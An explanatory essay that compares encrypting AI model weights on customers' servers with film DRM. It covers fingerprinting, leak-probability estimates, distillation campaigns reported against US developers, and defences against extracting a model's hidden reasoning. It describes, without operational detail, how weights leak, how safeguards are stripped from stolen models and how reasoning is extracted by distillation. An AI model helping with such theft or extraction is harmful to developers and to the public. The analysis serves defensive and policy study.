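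A simple check for the token would be useless, because a user who can edit the program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to mix the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training a new model. They prove this is possible if the model can be protected with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works while leaving it usable. The result is theoretical, and they expect the full system to take years of research.

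They also prove that no such lock can be perfect against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Such a user can train an imitation on the answers. Under simplified assumptions, the number of answers that is enough for this is roughly

*N* = *C* (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of models the customer chooses from, *ε* is the average squared error the customer will tolerate, *δ* is the accepted chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many answers. A quota can therefore make imitation harder, but it also limits how much the customer can use the model. The same trade-off applies even when a TEE works perfectly, because the customer still receives the answers.

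OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, lets the owner detect unauthorised use afterwards but does not block it. The owner trains distinctive responses, called fingerprints, into the model and can later use them to recognise it. Users put up money that they can lose if the owner catches them breaking the rules. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security".

Fingerprints can be useful even after readable weights leak. If a company sold access to a stolen model, the owner could send the model test questions and look for the expected responses. A different fingerprint in each customer's copy might also reveal who leaked it, unless the thief had trained the fingerprint away. The owner could not test the model if the thief ran it on a private server closed to outsiders.

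## Where the DRM comparison holds and where it fails

A streaming box playing a rented film and a bank's server running an encrypted AI model rely on nearly the same protection, and in both cases the machine's owner is an obvious potential attacker. The history of film DRM is therefore evidence about encrypted models, but the two cases differ in who the customers are and how much harm a leak does.

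| Feature | Rented film | Encrypted AI model | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the machine | The household | The company that licensed the model | Neither |
| Customers | Millions, mostly anonymous | Few, named and under contract | Model |
| Inspecting the machine | Impractical | Possible if the contract allows it | Model |
| Size of a readable copy | Gigabytes | Up to a terabyte or more | Model, slightly |
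| Equipment needed to use a leaked copy | A laptop | GPU servers, for the largest models | Model |
| Copying through the output | One viewing is enough | Takes a great many answers | Model |
| What one leak exposes | One title | The whole model, free of every limit | Film |
| Noticing a leak | Copies appear on pirate sites | The thief may keep the copy private | Film |
| Loss of value over time | Fast | Fast commercially, but dangerous abilities may last | Film |

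### What carries over from film

Film DRM's most impressive achievement is administrative. Studios use certification, revocation and contracts to keep rules in force on billions of devices that they neither make nor own. An AI developer could copy most of this system, and might need to govern only a few hundred servers of a few approved types.

The studios also decided how much protection they needed. Device makers that wanted premium films had to satisfy MovieLabs' specification. For AI servers, NVIDIA and the processor makers currently decide which attacks to defend against, and they exclude most physical ones. A group of AI developers could publish stricter requirements and withhold keys from servers that didn't meet them. They might have less bargaining power than the studios, though, because they need the same companies' chips to train and run their own models.

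An AI developer's customers are easier to govern than the people who bought PowerDVD. A bank's contract can provide for inspections, which would cost little compared with a server full of GPUs. Without that agreement, the developer would see very little. Ansari notes that the records cloud companies already keep, such as chip-hours and power draw, do not cover machines on customers' premises. Ansari distinguishes commercial adversaries from non-state groups and states. Contracts mainly restrain the commercial ones, since a foreign intelligence service that bribes one of the bank's technicians is not a party to the contract.

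The size of the file is a smaller advantage. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. The bank's network monitoring might detect an outside hacker or a lone employee sending that much data, but the bank itself can carry disks out of its building. It also already has the encrypted file, so someone who extracts the key needs to move very little data, since a typical key is 32 bytes long.

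### What a leak costs

DRM can succeed commercially even when it leaks constantly. Studios expect pirates to copy most films but still make money because many people pay soon after the release. One leaked film also leaves the rest of the catalogue intact. An AI developer may have only a handful of valuable models, so a single leak could cost it a large share of its business.

Anyone with readable weights can ignore the expiry date, quota, territorial limit and filter all at once. They may also be able to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that people can strip a model's safeguards within minutes. A pirated film is no more dangerous than a rented one, but a model without safeguards may do things that the developer never offered to any customer. The developer cannot stop this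 by revoking the key, because the thief no longer needs it.

The developer may not learn of the leak. AACS LA could respond to stolen disc keys because attackers published them. A rival company or a state might run a stolen model privately for years while the developer kept sending keys to the server that leaked it.

Developers have an advantage over film studios because a pirated film plays on any laptop, while the largest models need a server with several GPUs. Most people who pay for an AI service would therefore have no use for the raw file. If corporations mostly try to obey the law, as Biddle and colleagues thought, few businesses would buy access to a stolen model. The lost revenue might then be smaller than the training cost suggests. The cost of a server would not stop a rival laboratory or a state, which probably has suitable servers already.

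It also shrinks over time. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that hardware costs were falling by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued, equipment that costs $1 million today would cost about $168,000 in five years. More people could then afford to run the leaked model, whereas a leaked film gets no easier to play over time.

### Do models age as fast as films?

A defender of the precedent can reply that models also lose their value quickly. If so, the hardware only has to resist attack for a year or two, and the Xbox One's hardware lasted many times longer than that.

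Falling prices suggest that model weights lose commercial value quickly. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold, according to the AI Index figures that Gomes reports. Someone who stole GPT-3.5 at the start of that period would soon have had a model no more capable than ones other companies sold access to for almost nothing. If a model's commercial value halved every six months, a leak two years after release would threaten only a sixteenth as much value as a leak on the first day.

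People who copy models also prefer new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company caught the Chinese developer MiniMax during a distillation campaign, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

But older models were still worth copying. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the models that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had distilled since at least mid-2025. The list includes GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-4o, from 2024, alongside much newer models. Moonshot may have chosen some of them because they were cheap, so this is only modest evidence that old models keep their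 value.

A model can remain dangerous after it loses its market value. It loses customers when a better one appears, but it can still do everything it could before. If it could help someone make a pathogen in 2026, it could do so in 2030. Its usefulness for hacking might decline as companies fix the flaws it can find, but biology has no equivalent of a software update. Someone with the weights can also train the old model further, which nobody can do with an old film.

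A leak stops adding much danger once equally capable models without safeguards are free to download. If that took a year, the hardware would have given the world a year to prepare, which could be valuable. But the developer cannot know in advance how long it will take, because that depends on what other developers publish. The reply about ageing is therefore weak for a company worried about misuse, although it is a good one for a company protecting its revenue.

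### The chance of at least one leak

Since the first leak matters so much, the number of customers does too. Suppose that each site has a probability *p* of leaking the model in a given year, and that leaks at different sites are independent. All *N* sites stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Nobody has published a real value for *p*, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

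| Chance of a leak per site | With 50 sites | With 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

If protection is 99.9 per cent reliable at each site over a year, a developer with 1,000 sites would more likely than not lose the model within that year. To keep the annual risk below 1 per cent, each site would have to leak no more than about once in 100,000 years. Additional years raise the risk in the same way as additional customers. With 50 sites, each with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 22 per cent.

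A streaming service with a million devices and the same *p* would expect 1,000 leaks a year. It could still do good business because, under the darknet argument, the first good copy of a film causes most of the damage, and the studios have already learned to tolerate it.

A developer that cares only about money can include the risk of a leak in its price. If a leak would cost it $1 billion, each additional site adds roughly $1 million a year in expected losses, so the developer should charge at least that much extra. This calculation is less useful for a model that might help someone kill people, because the developer would bear only part of the harm and no licence fee would compensate the victims.

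The formula also assumes that leaks at different sites are independent. A class break would violate that assumption, because the servers share a chip design and usually run the same approved software, so the risk would rise at every site at once. The assumption would be reasonable only if the sole danger were individual dishonest employees. TEE.fail affected nearly all the server TEEs then on sale. If a discovery like that raised *p* from 0.1 to 5 per cent at each of 50 sites, the chance of at least one leak in the following year would rise from about 5 per cent to 92 per cent. Several earlier years without a leak would be no reassurance, because attackers would not yet have known about the flaw.

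Shared flaws can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose the only danger is one flaw that would expose every site at once and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being discovered each year. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 per cent a year whether the developer has 50 sites or 1,000, so limiting the number of customers gains the developer little, and the risk depends almost entirely on the chip. A class break would also expose the models of every other developer that ships to the same hardware, including developers with more careful customers.

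### Filming the screen and copying the answers

A service can encrypt a film all the way to the television, but the viewer has to see the picture, so somebody can record it with a camera. The closest equivalent for AI models is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that distillation can pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one with minimal loss of performance. CNAS (2026) says a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the large model and how often. Distillation also has many legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model.

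Someone who films a screen gets the whole film in one viewing, with a worse picture. Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's outputs, takes far more work and never yields the weights. But the copier can choose which skills to copy, and the new model runs without a TEE, key or permission. Anthropic thinks models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and in that respect distillation is more like a leak of the weights than a poor recording.

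In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it described a larger operation by people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, it would have matched the total reported in February in less than a week. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

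These accounts come from companies that want action against their competitors, and from the government they are asking to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked a separate campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The companies can probably count suspicious requests on their own services fairly well, but those counts do not measure how much of a rival model's ability came from the copied answers.

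Hardware cannot stop this leak, because even a perfect TEE has to deliver the model's answers. Gomes lists TEEs as the hardware defence against both model extraction and distillation, but they protect only against attempts to read the weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) says that the operators obtained protected information without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

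A quota might not prevent distillation either. The 90-day hospital licence described earlier allowed 9 billion tokens. The three agencies say that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, distilled "billions of tokens" of data from GPT-5.5. An allowance large enough for a busy hospital could therefore be large enough for a serious attempt at copying the model, though the hospital would have to use it on questions chosen for copying.

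#### Protecting the reasoning

The attackers in the OpenAI campaign tried to extract the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning. It described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that the attack success rate in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54% to 0.2% (*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026).

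OpenAI first tested whether hiding the reasoning was worthwhile. It trained two copies of the same student model on programming and defensive security tasks, one using summaries of a stronger model's reasoning and the other using the full text. After some further training, OpenAI gave both students two tests of hacking-related skill. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the student trained on the full text scored 36.0 per cent on ExploitBench, against 26.2 for the other, and 38.4 against 30.6 on SEC-bench Pro. With a much smaller allowance, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, with 18.0 against 13.6.

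Hiding a model's reasoning seems to make copying less effective without preventing it. A customer who sees only summaries of the reasoning can still train a fairly capable student model on them.

OpenAI also measured how often simulated attackers could get at the hidden text. Their average success rate on reasoning from earlier questions fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra's original defences to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra's, and on reasoning from the current question it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. However, each company was testing its own defences against attacks it knew about. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences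 look effective at first but fail once the copier trains its model further.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The later results make his claim more plausible for hosted services. Only some of the same methods would work on a customer's premises. The developer could still train the model to refuse requests for its reasoning, put filters in the approved software and keep the full reasoning inside the TEE.

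The developer would lose the defences that depend on watching many customers at once. OpenAI looks for connections between accounts and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of them a week. The US agencies recommend monitoring for unusual use, altering the answers given to suspected copiers and sharing information between companies. A developer that cannot see a bank's requests would struggle to do any of these. But it would know who the bank is, so nobody could hide behind thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the contract could forbid distillation.

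A copier might also buy conversations from legitimate customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks. A bank employee could sell stored answers without touching the server's case, and the developer would see nothing unusual. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard that expired in October, proposed signing every answer to show which model produced it. Signatures could expose a copy passed off as the original, but they would not prevent copying.

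### What customers object to

Measures against copying also inconvenience honest customers, as they did when AACS LA expired the keys of everyone's PC players. To protect its models' reasoning, Anthropic has stopped software developers from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation. The restriction covers new accounts on several models and all accounts on the latest two. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses. It says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's newer models discard later reasoning if a developer changes the history, which can raise costs, lengthen waits and sometimes worsen answers. OpenAI's document gave no error rate comparable to Anthropic's.

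A customer running encrypted model weights on its own server gives up more than a buyer of DRM-protected media does. It has bought the machine, and perhaps a special room and power supply for it, but if the model gives strange answers, the customer's engineers cannot examine the weights or attach their usual tools to find out why.

The developer can fairly reply that the bank knew the terms when it signed and can still use the server for anything else. Licensed chips of the kind that Rohlf criticised in 2024 would be more intrusive. A bank can also negotiate, unlike someone buying a film player, though it has less room to do so if only one or two developers sell a model good enough for the job.

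Reliance on the developer's key service is a more practical problem. Suppose permission to run the model lasts 24 hours and the bank's server renews it every 12. An outage at the key service would have to last at least 12 hours to stop a running model, but a server that restarted during the outage could not get its key. Month-long permissions would nearly eliminate the risk of interruption, but they would make revocation as slow as in the offline hospital example.

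Some customers want a model on their own premises so that a foreign company or government cannot cut them off. Gomes warns that cheaper AI would not end dependence on foreign providers. Encrypted weights solve only part of this problem. A hospital in Brazil could keep its patients' records in the building and still lose the model if the American developer stopped sending keys, whether by choice or on the US government's orders.

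Customers who find this unacceptable can download a model with public weights instead. Gomes expects restricting access without good alternatives to push people towards informal channels and suppliers outside Western rules. Strict conditions might protect one developer's model while moving some customers to models with no enforceable limits. More customers would stay in the encrypted arrangement if the developer's model were much better than the downloadable ones.

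Protected content can stay locked after support ends, as happened with Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs after Intel dropped SGX. If an AI developer retires a model or goes bankrupt, the bank may have a terabyte of encrypted data that nobody will unlock. A newer model is not always a substitute, because the bank may have spent months testing the old one or may need to run it again to explain a lending decision to a court.

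The customer could ask the developer to leave a copy of the key with an escrow agent, an independent party that would release it if support ended. But someone might steal the key from the agent, and releasing it would let the customer read the weights. A developer might accept that for an obsolete commercial model but not for one it still considered dangerous. The agent could instead take over the key service and release the key only to approved TEEs. The bank could then go on using the model for as long as its old servers worked and the chip makers kept fixing flaws in them.
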